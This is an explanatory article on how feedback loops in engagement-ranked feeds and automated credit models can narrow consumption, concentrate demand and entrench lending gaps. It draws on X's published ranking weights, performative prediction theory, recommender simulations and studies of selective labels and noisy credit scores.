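# Feedback loops in personalised feeds and automated lending: extreme opinions and widening economic gaps

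## How feeds and credit models come to learn from their own choices

In machine learning, a feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's outputs change the data that later versions of the system learn from or act on. Two common examples are recommender systems and credit models. A recommender system chooses and orders items, such as posts or videos, for each user of a platform. A credit model estimates how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. Engineers fit both to records of past behaviour, and both then help to produce new records. A platform records reactions to the posts its recommender displayed, and a lender records repayments on the loans its model approved. From time to time, engineers retrain each system, fitting it again to the newer data.

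Critics fear that these personalised feeds push political opinion to extremes, and that automated lending entrenches or widens economic gaps between groups. The evidence is very uneven, consisting of proofs about simplified models, computer simulations and measurements on real people. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research on recommenders in *Human-AI coevolution* and found only a handful of studies that follow the loop itself. Most data sets record what users chose but not what the platform had just recommended to them. Outside researchers also do not know how often platforms retrain their recommenders.

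### How a feed ranks posts

X (Twitter until 2023) has published much of the code behind its For You feed, which makes it a convenient example. When a user opens the app, the system gathers candidate posts. Some come from accounts that the user follows. Others come from strangers, and to find them the software turns the user's history into a list of numbers, does the same for every post, and looks for the posts whose numbers match best. Filters remove duplicates, old posts and blocked authors. A large neural network then estimates, for each remaining candidate, the chance that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it, linger over it, block its author or report it. In the notes to its code, X (2026) gives the rule that combines these estimates:

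score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Engagement ranking scores each item by the predicted chance that the user will click, reply, share or keep watching, and puts the highest-scoring items at the top.

The company chooses the weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, written for the Russian site SecurityLab, lists those that X released on 13 August 2026: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a link to the post, −43.2 for pressing "not interested" and −234 for a report. Suppose the network gives a post a 10 per cent chance of a like, a 1 per cent chance of a reply and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a report. The like and the reply each add 0.05, the report subtracts 0.0234, and the post scores about 0.077. The weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities, not the number of reactions a post has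 already had, so some readers of the code were wrong to conclude that one report cancels out 468 likes. Reports are on average more than a thousand times less likely than likes, so with a small weight they would hardly affect the score.

Any list of weights goes out of date quickly. In Twitter's 2023 formula, a reply counted for as much as 27 retweets, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. By August 2026, the ratio was five to one. By early December, the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had moved to −55.72, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

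The user's logged reactions affect later feeds in two ways. Recent likes and replies are part of the network's input, so a like tonight can change tomorrow's feed without any retraining. Retraining on the accumulated logs also changes the network itself. X says it has removed every hand-written rule about what makes a post relevant and relies on engagement history instead, so its ranking model depends heavily on reactions to earlier feeds.

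Those reactions cover a small part of what the system considered. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned walkthrough of the August code, each request starts with a few thousand candidates, of which 50 survive scoring and 35 reach the screen. X gets no data from that visit on how the user would have reacted to the rest. A safeguard against abuse narrows the record further. Antipov notes that a negative reaction counts for ranking only if the post appeared in the person's home feed, so that a crowd arriving through a shared link can't sink a post by reporting it. The code also includes a little exploration, which means deliberately showing items that the model does not favour in order to learn from the result. One post with fewer than 1,000 views, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, can move up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place.

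Published code does not show how strong the loop is. As the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted about the 2023 release, the effect of a higher score on a post's reach depends on how users react at each step, and only the company can measure that.

### How a lender scores an applicant

A credit model makes fewer decisions than a feed, and each one matters more to the person concerned. The applicant supplies facts such as income and existing debts, and the lender may add a credit score, a number summarising how the applicant has handled earlier debts. The lender doesn't yet know whether the applicant will repay, so the model estimates the chance of repayment from the records of earlier borrowers. A rule then turns the estimate into a decision. In the simplest version, one threshold applies to everyone, and applicants above it get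 the loan. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes this version for automated decisions generally.

A lender's threshold for approving a loan should be its break-even probability, the chance of repayment at which the loan neither gains nor loses money on average. If a loan earns the lender 100 euros when the borrower repays and costs it 600 when the borrower defaults, the break-even probability is 600 ÷ (600 + 100), or about 86 per cent. The borrower's break-even probability is different, because a default harms borrowers and lenders in different ways. A lender can also charge riskier applicants more instead of refusing them. If the same loan earns 200 euros, the break-even probability falls to 75 per cent, and some riskier applicants become worth accepting.

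Months or years later, the borrower has repaid or defaulted. The lender adds that result and the facts on the application to the data for the next round of training. Refused applicants add nothing to this data because they had no loan to repay.

### Five kinds of loop

A decision can feed back into the system at several points. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) classifies these loops by the part of the process that the decision alters, and checks the scheme against 24 papers on the subject.

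| Loop | What the decision alters | In a feed | In lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up for the next decision | Users who see nothing of interest leave the platform | People from a group that often meets refusal stop applying |
| Individual | The person's real opinions, interests or means | An article shifts a reader's view of a political issue | A loan or a refusal changes the person's real ability to repay |
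| Feature | The recorded facts that serve as the model's input | Recorded viewing time depends on what the recommender offered | Repayment raises the borrower's credit score and default lowers it |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | The platform sees no reaction to a post it did not show | The lender sees no repayment record for a refused applicant |
| Outcome | The result that the model is trying to predict | A recommendation makes a click likelier while the user's interests stay the same | A higher interest rate makes default likelier |

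Lending can contain all five loops at once. The individual and feature loops are the easiest to confuse, because a person's circumstances and the record of them usually change together. The two diverge when people deliberately adapt to the model. For example, an applicant who opens several credit lines to look like an experienced borrower improves their record without becoming more able to repay. Pagan and colleagues call a loop adversarial when it works through this kind of strategic response.

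To see what each loop does on its own, they simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups and a single item to recommend. In most runs, average interest in the item, on a scale from 0 to 1, starts at 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2. A simple statistical model predicts each user's interest from past clicks, and the platform recommends the item to anyone whose predicted interest exceeds 0.5.

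With only the sampling loop switched on, users who did not get the recommendation left, and newcomers joined in proportion to each group's current share. After 10,000 steps, group 2 had shrunk from 504 users to 89, and it stayed there. The individual loop pushed the two groups' interests towards opposite ends of the scale. The outcome loop introduced bias into a model that had started without any. The model ended up overestimating group 1's interest by about 0.2 and underestimating group 2's by the same amount, because it had learned to predict clicks that its own recommendations had encouraged or discouraged.

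The other two runs ended better. In the model loop run, predictions for group 1 soon became accurate, while those for group 2 stayed poor for a long time because so few of its members received the item. But a few crossed the threshold by chance, and the model slowly learned about the rest of the group from their reactions. In the feature run, both groups had the same average interest, but the platform's records understated group 2's by 0.2. Each round brought new, accurate observations, and the error had disappeared after 50,000 steps. Pagan and colleagues conclude that feedback loops can "perpetuate, reinforce, or even reduce" bias.

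All of these results follow from the rules the researchers wrote into the simulation. The individual loop splits users because the researchers assumed that every recommendation strengthens an interest and every omission weakens it. Experiments would have to test whether people respond that way. The simulation does show that the presence of a loop isn't enough to predict the direction of its effect. A loop also doesn't have to spiral out of control, since most of the simulated platforms settled into a steady state, though in some cases a badly skewed one.

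### Models that change what they predict

Economists faced this problem long before computer scientists did. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast changes the activity it describes, and so cannot be relied on. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can in principle allow for this effect. As long as the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one possible forecast would come true if published. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea from there to machine learning, which had mostly assumed that the world does not change while a model learns from it.

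Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, dropped that assumption. Let θ stand for the parameters of a model, the numbers that training adjusts. In place of one fixed distribution of data they put D(θ), the distribution of people and outcomes that arises once model θ is in use. Prediction is performative when D(θ) changes with θ. The error that counts is then the performative risk, the average error of a model on the data that it brings about itself:

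PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a single case, made up of a person's features and the outcome, and ℓ measures the model's error on that case. Perdomo and colleagues describe retraining as repeated risk minimisation. Engineers deploy model θₜ, collect data from D(θₜ), and choose as θₜ₊₁ the model with the smallest error on those data. If retraining returns the model already in use, that model is *performatively stable*. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk.

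A stable model may not be optimal. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to a feed with equal numbers of keen and reluctant viewers. Without the model's influence, keen viewers click on a certain type of video with probability ½ + μ and reluctant viewers with probability ½ − μ. The model predicts ½ + θ for keen viewers and ½ − θ for reluctant ones. Its predictions shift the true probability by a fraction ε of their distance from one half, so keen viewers click with probability ½ + μ + εθ.

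If μ and ε are both 0.2, engineers working from data that predate the model choose θ = 0.2 and predict that 70 per cent of keen viewers will click. Once the model is running, 74 per cent do. The engineers retrain it to predict 74 per cent, and the click rate rises to 74.8 per cent. With further retraining, θ converges on μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the predicted and actual click rates are both 75 per cent. The predictions then match the records exactly, but the model itself caused five of those 75 percentage points.

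The optimal model has a larger θ than the stable model, at μ/(1 − 2ε), or one third. It gives keen viewers an 83 per cent chance of clicking, but only about 77 per cent click. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 against 0.188 for the stable model, because its exaggerated predictions make both kinds of viewer behave more lopsidedly, and so more predictably. "Optimal" in this theory refers only to prediction error. The calculation ignores the viewers' own interests, and here it favours the model that changes their behaviour more.

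A model can reduce its error in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. It learns when it fits current behaviour, and steers when it shifts behaviour towards something easier to fit. In the example, each round of retraining is designed only to fit current behaviour, but retraining still moves the viewers from 70 per cent to 75.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that retraining settles on a stable model if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point and sides that curve upwards everywhere) and people's behaviour does not react too sharply to small changes in the model. The distance to the stable model then shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. In the example the factor is ε, so each round closes four fifths of the remaining gap. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. The neural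 networks behind large feeds do not meet the convexity condition, so the theorem does not guarantee that retraining them will settle.

Reaching a stable point does not show that a model is working well. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers, because the data collected there are always consistent with the model. An engineer can test for stability by collecting current data and checking whether retraining changes the model. Testing whether the model is optimal is much harder, because current data generally do not show how people would behave under a different one.

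In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out another limit of the basic theory, which assumes that the population responds to each model as though it were the first. This assumption does not fit a default that stays on a credit file for years or an opinion that hardens over many months. Later versions of the theory add a state that carries over from one round to the next.

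### Missing records and changed people

Performative prediction covers two different problems. The first is censored data, where the model learns only from the cases it selected. In the standard example, which statisticians call selective labels, a lender never sees whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The second is influence, where the model's choices change the opinions or finances of the people it makes predictions about, or the credit files that other lenders will read.

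To see the difference, suppose a bank approved every applicant for a year on ordinary terms. It would soon fill the gaps in its censored data by finding out how the people it used to refuse repay their loans, but it would not undo the damage to someone whom an earlier high interest rate had pushed into default. Similarly, a platform can find out whether a user likes gardening by showing her a few gardening videos, but it can't find out what she would have liked if the feed had never shaped her taste.

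Of the five loops, the model loop involves censoring, and the individual, feature and outcome loops involve influence. The sampling loop involves both, since refusals discourage people from applying, and those people are then missing from the data. Influence on the person is particularly hard to detect afterwards. Pagan and colleagues observe that when earlier decisions have changed people's real circumstances, the data may describe those circumstances correctly, so a data quality check will reveal no errors.

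Logs alone are seldom enough to show which problem is present, if either is. Someone who clicks only on posts from one party may have been shown little else, may have come to support that party by reading about it, or may have favoured it all along.

### Which polarisation, which gap

The claim that feeds polarise people can mean several things, and a study that finds one of them has not necessarily found the others. Extremisation means that individual people move away from the middle, for instance from +1 to +3 on a scale of political opinion from −5 (far left) to +5 (far right). Separation of two camps means that the camps' average positions move further apart. This can happen without anyone changing an opinion, if left-leaning members of the right-wing party and right-leaning members of the left-wing party switch parties.

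Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. A voter who rates her own party at 80 out of 100 and its rival at 40 has a gap of 40 points. If her rating of the rival drops to 20, the gap grows to 60, even though her views on taxes and schools haven't changed. A feed might also shift everyone's views in the same direction. If the whole population moves one point to the right, the camps stay as far apart as before, but people at +3 become more extreme and people at −3 become more moderate. A study that measured only the average distance from the centre could miss this shift completely.

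In lending, "disparity" can refer to a difference between groups in approval, price or prediction error. If a lender accepts 70 per cent of applicants from one group and 50 per cent from another, the approval gap is 20 percentage points. The price gap is the difference in what accepted borrowers from each group pay. A gap in prediction error means the model's estimates are less accurate for one group, or are consistently too high or too low for it. Such errors can produce an approval gap even when all applicants face the same threshold, because a group whose repayment the model underestimates will fall below the threshold more often than it should.

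These gaps can move in opposite directions. A lender that starts accepting riskier applicants from the second group at high interest rates narrows the approval gap but may widen the price gap. Over five years, an approval gap of 20 points might persist at 20 or widen to 25. Neither pattern is enough to establish whether a feedback loop was involved. A loop may sustain a steady gap that would otherwise have closed, and a gap may grow without any loop because the two groups' incomes diverged for other reasons.

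## Learning from clicks that the recommender itself arranged

Retraining can give a recommender wrong estimates of users' tastes even if those tastes never change. The log holds no reactions to posts that the feed left out, so it contains nothing that could correct an underestimate of their appeal, a problem called exposure bias. For posts that did appear, a click may owe as much to a place at the top of the screen as to the user's interest. If engineers treat such clicks purely as a measure of taste, the retraining is confounded, meaning that it attributes the combined effect of position and interest to interest alone.

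The same problem distorts testing. Engineers often judge a new model by how well it predicts clicks held back from training, but, as *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out, those clicks also come only from recommended items. If the new model would have put a gardening video first but the old one never showed it, the log has no clicks on that video, and the new model gets no credit for it, however much viewers would have liked it. Such tests favour models that resemble the one that collected the data. The data set *KuaiRand* (2022) avoids the problem by recording about 1.2 million reactions to videos that a short-video app picked at random.

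### Two posts with the same click rate

Suppose two posts have the same true click rate of 10 per cent. The platform shows each of them 100 times, and by chance the first gets 12 clicks and the second gets 8. The platform then shows only the post with the higher recorded rate. After 900 more showings, the first post has about 102 clicks in 1,000, or 10.2 per cent. Its estimate has fallen almost to the true rate but is still above 8 per cent, so the platform keeps showing it. The second post's estimate stays at 8 per cent, even if the platform retrains the recommender every hour, because nobody sees the post again.

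A long run of bad luck could still pull the first post's average below 8 per cent and bring the second post back, but the chance of that ever happening is about one in eight. Users lose nothing in this example because the posts are equally good, but the second author loses an audience. If the second post's true rate were 12 per cent, users would lose too.

These errors don't cancel out over many posts. A post with a lucky start is shown more, which pulls its estimate back towards the true rate, but one with an unlucky start is shown less, so its estimate stays low. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that estimates are therefore too low on average under a broad class of rules that favour whatever has done well so far. In their smallest case, the platform shows two posts once each and gives a third showing to the leader, or to the first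 post if they tie. If both posts have a true click rate of 10 per cent, their formulas give an average estimate of 9.55 per cent for the first and 5.95 per cent for the second. The theorem applies to a particular post at a time fixed in advance. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that the estimate for whichever post is leading can be too high, as the 12 per cent was in the example.

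Real recommenders are less easily stuck than this, because a click on one post also gives the model information about similar posts. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out when that is enough for a rule that always shows the item it currently rates best. They found that the rule can get stuck for good if there is a "decoy", a mistaken estimate of users' tastes that ranks an inferior item first but predicts that item's click rate correctly. The platform keeps showing the item, and the clicks keep matching the prediction. The probability of getting stuck is above zero but may be very small. Variety among users can prevent it, provided that a simple linear formula links their traits to their clicks. Under looser assumptions about how similar users behave, the rule can fail in almost every case.

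### Simulated users whose tastes never change

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes to see how confounded retraining affects a whole community. Ten new items arrived at each of 100 steps, and every user chose one item per step, never the same one twice. Four of the recommenders were simple versions of real ones. One suggested the most popular items, another suggested items with attributes the user had chosen before, and a third suggested items the user's friends had chosen. The fourth used matrix factorisation, which infers hidden traits of users and items from past choices. For comparison, a fifth recommended items at random, and an ideal one knew every user's true tastes.

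In one version, the researchers trained each recommender once, after 50 steps. In the other, they retrained it at every step after the tenth. They then paired each user with the one whom the recommender considered most similar, and measured how far the two had chosen the same things:

overlap = items that both users chose ÷ items that either user chose

If two users have each chosen ten items and five are the same, they share five of 15 different items, an overlap of one third. Some overlap is desirable because people with similar tastes should often get the same items. When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference faded. With repeated retraining, all four realistic recommenders raised the overlap above the ideal level. The overlap kept growing with further cycles, but the recommendations did not become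 correspondingly more useful. The users who benefited least from the platform tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to their partner's.

The finding depends heavily on how users are paired. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt the simulation and at first paired users by their true tastes, which never change, instead of by the recommender's current estimate of those tastes. The two versions differed by one line of code among hundreds. When users were paired by true tastes, matrix factorisation and the attribute-based recommender made them *less* alike than the ideal recommender did. Both ways of measuring sameness are reasonable. *T-RECS* (2021), a software paper by the same group, reviewed 14 broadly similar simulation studies and found that no two used the same measures, which makes their results hard to combine.

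### Popular films and a minority of viewers

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started with about a million real ratings that 6,040 people had given to 3,706 films on the website MovieLens. They trained three recommenders, let simulated versions of these people accept some of the suggestions, added the new ratings to the records and retrained, repeating this 20 times. The average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three recommenders, and the share of the catalogue that appeared in anybody's list shrank.

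Their explanation takes one line of algebra. Suppose the records hold N ratings, and the recommender suggests films that are more popular than the average film in those records by an amount θ. Adding K ratings of suggested films raises the average popularity in the records by

Kθ / (N + K)

The next model learns from the new average and starts from a higher point. The argument assumes that θ stays above zero, so it applies to recommenders that already lean towards popular items, but it doesn't show that every recommender does.

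Women were the minority in these data and had given about a quarter of the ratings. Over the 20 rounds, the mix of genres in their profiles changed more than the mix in men's profiles. Most of the recommended films were ones that men had rated, and as these were added to women's profiles, the profiles drifted towards the average of a mostly male population. The difference between the two groups shrank sharply. Mansoury and colleagues stress that the women's profiles changed, not their real preferences. A recommender working from those profiles would therefore serve the women less well.

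### More variety for each person, less for everyone together

A recommender can widen each person's choices and still concentrate demand. For example, 100 people might each eat only at their own local café until an app sends them all to the same five famous restaurants. Each person then visits five places instead of one, but the 100 cafés lose their customers.

Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo (2026), in *The urban impact of AI*, found this pattern in a simulation based on the recorded outings of 1,083 New Yorkers. The real data determined what kind of place each simulated person went to next, such as a bar or a museum. The person then chose a venue, either from a recommended list or by a standard model of how people move around a city. The researchers retrained the recommender every week and measured inequality between venues with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all venues get equal numbers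 of visits and approaches 1 when a single venue gets nearly all of them.

MultiVAE had the strongest effects of the recommenders. When people went from not using its recommendations to relying on them completely, the average person's Gini coefficient fell from about 0.2 to 0.09, meaning that people spread their visits more evenly. For the city as a whole, however, the coefficient rose by about 47 per cent, to 0.7. The most popular tenth of venues accounted for 33 per cent of the links between people and venues in the original data, but 57 per cent of the simulated first visits. By contrast, a recommender that suggests venues similar to those a person has already visited slightly reduced inequality between venues. Mauro and colleagues call the work a what-if analysis because they had no data on how people respond to real recommendations.

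Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, tested whether the extra variety lasts. They simulated two years of shopping by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening by 366 users of the music service Last.fm, with eight recommenders and monthly retraining. An adoption rate set how often users picked from a recommended list of 20 instead of choosing for themselves. By the end, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates had spread their listening more evenly, and Amazon customers showed the same effect, but weaker. However, total sales on Amazon became more concentrated. Under one recommender, the Gini coefficient for products was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always did. Coffee, the best-seller, sold 36 per cent more at an adoption rate of 80 per cent than at 20 per cent, while electrical outlets sold 86 per cent less. Overall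 concentration changed much less on Last.fm.

However, individual diversity fell month by month at every adoption rate and under all eight recommenders. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the loop gradually narrows what people consume, but the recommender can't be the only cause, because diversity fell even at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody follows a recommendation. The rules for independent choice may be partly responsible, since four fifths of the items that users consider on their own are already popular or in their personal history. The diversity measure also captures only how evenly people divide their consumption among the items they have used, so a listener who alternates between two artists counts as perfectly diverse.

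### Narrower choices and extreme opinions

None of these simulations models political opinions, and the narrowing they describe is different from people becoming more extreme. Chaney's users end with the tastes they had at the start. In Mansoury's simulation, the minority moves towards the average, and the two groups become more alike rather than moving apart. A news feed could narrow to three moderate outlets without making anyone more extreme. A narrow feed can produce extreme opinions only if what people see also changes what they believe, an effect that other models add.

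### Simulated users and real ones

All four simulations make assumptions about how readily people follow recommendations, and some of these assumptions are strong. In Chaney's simulation, an item in tenth place has to appeal to a user more than six times as much as the item in first place to be chosen ahead of it. Mansoury's users accept films according to the films' position in the list, so a viewer who hates horror films is as likely to accept one as anybody else. Mauro and Barlacchi give everyone in a given run the same chance of following the recommender. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) argues that a realistic model of users is at least as hard to build as a good recommender, and that simulated users are better suited to probing extreme cases.

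Real viewers respond to recommendations, but selectively. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a statistical model to the viewing of two million Netflix users. They estimated that recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that the user watches it. They then compared the users to whom Netflix recommends a title with average users who don't get the recommendation. The effect of simply being shown the title explained only 6.8 per cent of the difference in viewing. About half came from the first group's existing interest in the title, and 42 per cent from Netflix picking people on whom a recommendation has an unusually large effect. Simulations in which users always choose the top item on the list therefore probably exaggerate the feedback loop.

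Field experiments have found opposite effects on variety. In one, reported in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, 2020), Spotify gave some users podcast recommendations based on their taste in music, and gave others the podcasts most popular in their demographic group. Personalisation reduced the variety of podcasts that individuals streamed by 11.51 per cent and raised the variety across all users by 5.96 per cent, the reverse of the result in the New York simulation. But *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study of real shoppers in which two recommenders led individuals to buy a wider range of products while concentrating total sales on fewer products. Different baselines may explain part of the disagreement, since Spotify compared personal recommendations with popular podcasts, whereas the simulated New Yorkers would otherwise have chosen for themselves.

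The algorithm matters too. In a 60-day experiment on 8.5 million subscribers in 2025, Netflix froze its recommender for some and kept improving it for the rest. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, found that the improvements moved viewing from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, with little change for the most obscure. Their explanation is that a recommender falls back on hits when it knows too little about other titles, and a better one can learn from fewer views. The researchers all worked for Netflix, and they compared a newer recommender with an older one, so they did not measure the effect of the feedback loop itself. Still, the result is a reason for caution about simulations that use older methods. Matrix factorisation, which Chaney and Mansoury both tested in some form, was Netflix's own method about a decade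 ago, and Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that going back to it would reduce total viewing and its variety.

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) reports a live experiment that is closer to the case of the two posts. A platform reserved some slots for new and rarely shown items, and more items went on to gain an audience. This suggests that some had lacked clicks only because so few users had seen them.

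## Learning only from the loans that were approved

A platform loses almost nothing by testing a neglected video on a few hundred users, but a lender has to risk a loan to learn whether it misjudged an applicant, and the answer may take years. Lending data therefore have selective labels, meaning that the lender knows the income and debts of everyone who applied but sees the outcome, or label, only for the applicants it accepted.

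The missing outcomes can far outnumber the known ones. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) assembled 390,644 loan applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American company that matched borrowers with investors online. Only 53,367, about 14 per cent, led to loans with a known outcome. Another 180,903 had a recorded credit score below 660, LendingClub's minimum at the time, and none led to a loan.

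These records alone show very little about the applicants as a whole. If everyone without a known outcome would have defaulted, the overall repayment rate would be 86 percentage points lower than if all of them would have repaid. The records are compatible with both extremes, and a larger sample collected in the same way would not narrow the range.

A lender can narrow the range by assuming that refused applicants would have behaved like accepted ones with similar records. This is a reasonable starting point for the roughly 156,000 missing cases with scores of 660 or above. Below 660, no applicants were accepted, so a model can only extrapolate from higher scores.

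The gap also makes it harder to choose between models. Mansouri compared three by their average error on the worst 5 per cent of predictions, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A logistic regression (a standard formula for predicting yes-or-no outcomes) that gave defaults extra weight did best on issued loans alone. It did worst when Mansouri included estimated outcomes for all applicants, with an error of 0.813, against 0.805 for an ordinary logistic regression and 0.733 for a model made of many small decision trees. The new ranking is uncertain because it relies on extending the pattern below 660.

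A minimum credit score can keep much more of one group than of another out of a lender's data. *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, gives median credit scores of 743 for White, 671 for Hispanic and 604 for Black Americans. With these medians, a minimum of 660 would exclude more than half of Black Americans but fewer than half of White or Hispanic Americans, though these scores may not match the ones LendingClub used in 2012.

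### Why mistaken pessimism lasts

Suppose a lender earns 300 euros on a loan if the borrower repays and loses 700 if the borrower defaults, so it breaks even when the chance of repayment is 70 per cent. The lender judges a certain type of applicant by 50 earlier loans. If 40 of those borrowers repaid, it estimates an 80 per cent chance of repayment and lends. If the true rate is now 60 per cent, it loses 100 euros per loan on average, but it also learns from the results that its estimate was too high. After 50 more loans, it has lost about 5,000 euros and seen about 70 repayments in 100 loans overall. Its estimate has fallen to the break-even point, and it is about to stop lending.

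Now suppose that only 30 of the 50 earlier borrowers repaid, perhaps because the loans date from a recession, and that the true repayment rate is now 80 per cent. The lender estimates 60 per cent and refuses everyone of this type. If it made another 50 loans, this record would also reach 70 repayments in 100, and the lender would earn about 5,000 euros while correcting its mistake. But it makes no more of these loans, so the estimate stays at 60 per cent. The post with the unlucky start had the same problem, since nobody saw it again.

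Lenders are more likely to make this kind of error about groups with little data. Suppose 80 per cent of people in each of two groups would repay, and the lender has made 100 loans to the first group and ten to the second. Bad luck alone has a less than 1 per cent chance of pushing the first group's recorded repayment rate below 70 per cent, but a 12 per cent chance for the second. The lender then stops lending to the unlucky group, so that group's record stays short. This can happen even if the lender is not prejudiced.

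Real lenders can sometimes learn about the kinds of applicants they usually refuse. A model may learn about one type of applicant from similar types, and some lenders deliberately approve a few applicants their model would refuse. A competitor may also see an opportunity in the people the first lender turns away.

### The subprime trap

Competition doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. In *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending*, Bouyamourn and Tolbert (2025) describe a market in which a second bank lends to the refused group at a higher price, and the first bank never learns that it was wrong. They wanted to explain an earlier finding that Black and Hispanic borrowers in the United States, including those with good credit records, were concentrated at lenders that more often make high-cost loans.

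The model has a mainstream bank with low interest rates and a subprime bank with high ones. Applicants belong to a majority or a minority group, and at the mainstream rate, loans to either group earn the same positive profit on average. But the mainstream bank overestimates the variance of the profit from the minority group, which is how widely that profit swings around the average.

This matters because each bank has a value-at-risk limit, which caps the probability of a large loss and takes priority over profit. Suppose loans to the minority group earn 10 million euros a year on average, and the bank accepts at most a 5 per cent chance of losing more than 40 million. If profits follow a bell curve, 5 per cent of outcomes lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average. Considering this group alone, the bank can therefore lend only if it believes that the standard deviation is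 no more than

(10 + 40) / 1.645 ≈ 30.4 million euros

The true standard deviation is 25 million, well within the limit, but the bank believes it is 32 million and refuses the whole group. The subprime bank may hold the same belief and still lend, because higher interest gives it more protection against losses. In Bouyamourn and Tolbert's formula, a 50 per cent premium raises the average profit from 10 to 15 million and the highest acceptable standard deviation to 33.4 million.

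Each bank sees repayments only on its own loans. The mainstream bank makes no loans to the minority group, so it receives no new data about the group, keeps its estimate of 32 million and refuses the group again the next year. Bouyamourn and Tolbert prove that this is an equilibrium, meaning that neither bank has a reason to change its lending decisions given its beliefs and the other's behaviour. Minority borrowers pay the higher rate indefinitely, though the mainstream bank would lend to them if it knew the true variance.

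A temporary subsidy can end the trap. In the example, a payment of about 2.6 million euros a year would initially bring the mainstream bank within its limit. The bank then lends, observes the results and lowers its estimate of the variance. The payment shrinks with the estimate and stops when the estimate falls below 30.4 million. Bouyamourn and Tolbert prove that, with probability one, the bank needs no further subsidy after some finite time. From then on, the subprime bank has to drop its premium or lose all its borrowers.

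The proof does not limit how much the subsidy could cost. In the model, the bank gives its initial belief no more weight than a single observation, so new data soon outweigh it. A bank that gave its initial belief more weight would need the subsidy for longer. If profits from the minority group really were too variable, the subsidy would never end. The trap also depends on the subprime bank not sharing its repayment data. Where lenders report to a credit bureau, which collects and shares repayment records, the mainstream bank could learn from its competitor's loans. Bouyamourn and Tolbert show that such a trap is possible but do not estimate how many borrowers are caught in one.

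### Thin files and noisy scores

Credit bureaus have much less information about some people than about others. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the anonymised credit reports of 50 million Americans to data on their incomes, ethnicity and mortgages. They tested how well a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicts default among all mortgage applicants, including those whom lenders refuse. Refused applicants had no mortgage to repay, but more than 90 per cent of all applicants had at least one other form of credit. The researchers therefore checked whether refused applicants fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the two years after applying.

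Blattner and Nelson measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who repays above a randomly chosen person who defaults. The AUC was 7 per cent lower for minority applicants than for other applicants, and 9 per cent lower for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes than for the rest.

A lower AUC points to scores that are noisy, meaning scattered around their correct values, rather than statistically biased, meaning too low or too high on average. If a bureau set every minority applicant's score 50 points too low, their order would stay the same, so the AUC within the group would not change. Using a separate model of how mortgage lenders make decisions, Blattner and Nelson estimated that the standard deviation of the noise is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others.

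Noise hurts strong applicants in particular, because a careful lender gives less weight to an unreliable score. Suppose that for majority applicants, the noise is half as large as the real differences in creditworthiness. The lender's best estimate for an applicant then moves 80 per cent of the way from the group's average to the applicant's score. If the noise is 2.2 times that size, the estimate moves only 45 per cent of the way. An applicant who scores 100 points above the group's average is treated as 80 points above it in the first case and 45 in the second. If approval requires an estimate 60 points above average, the applicant gets the loan only in the first case. In a group whose average member qualifies, noise can instead help weak applicants, because a bad score counts for less.

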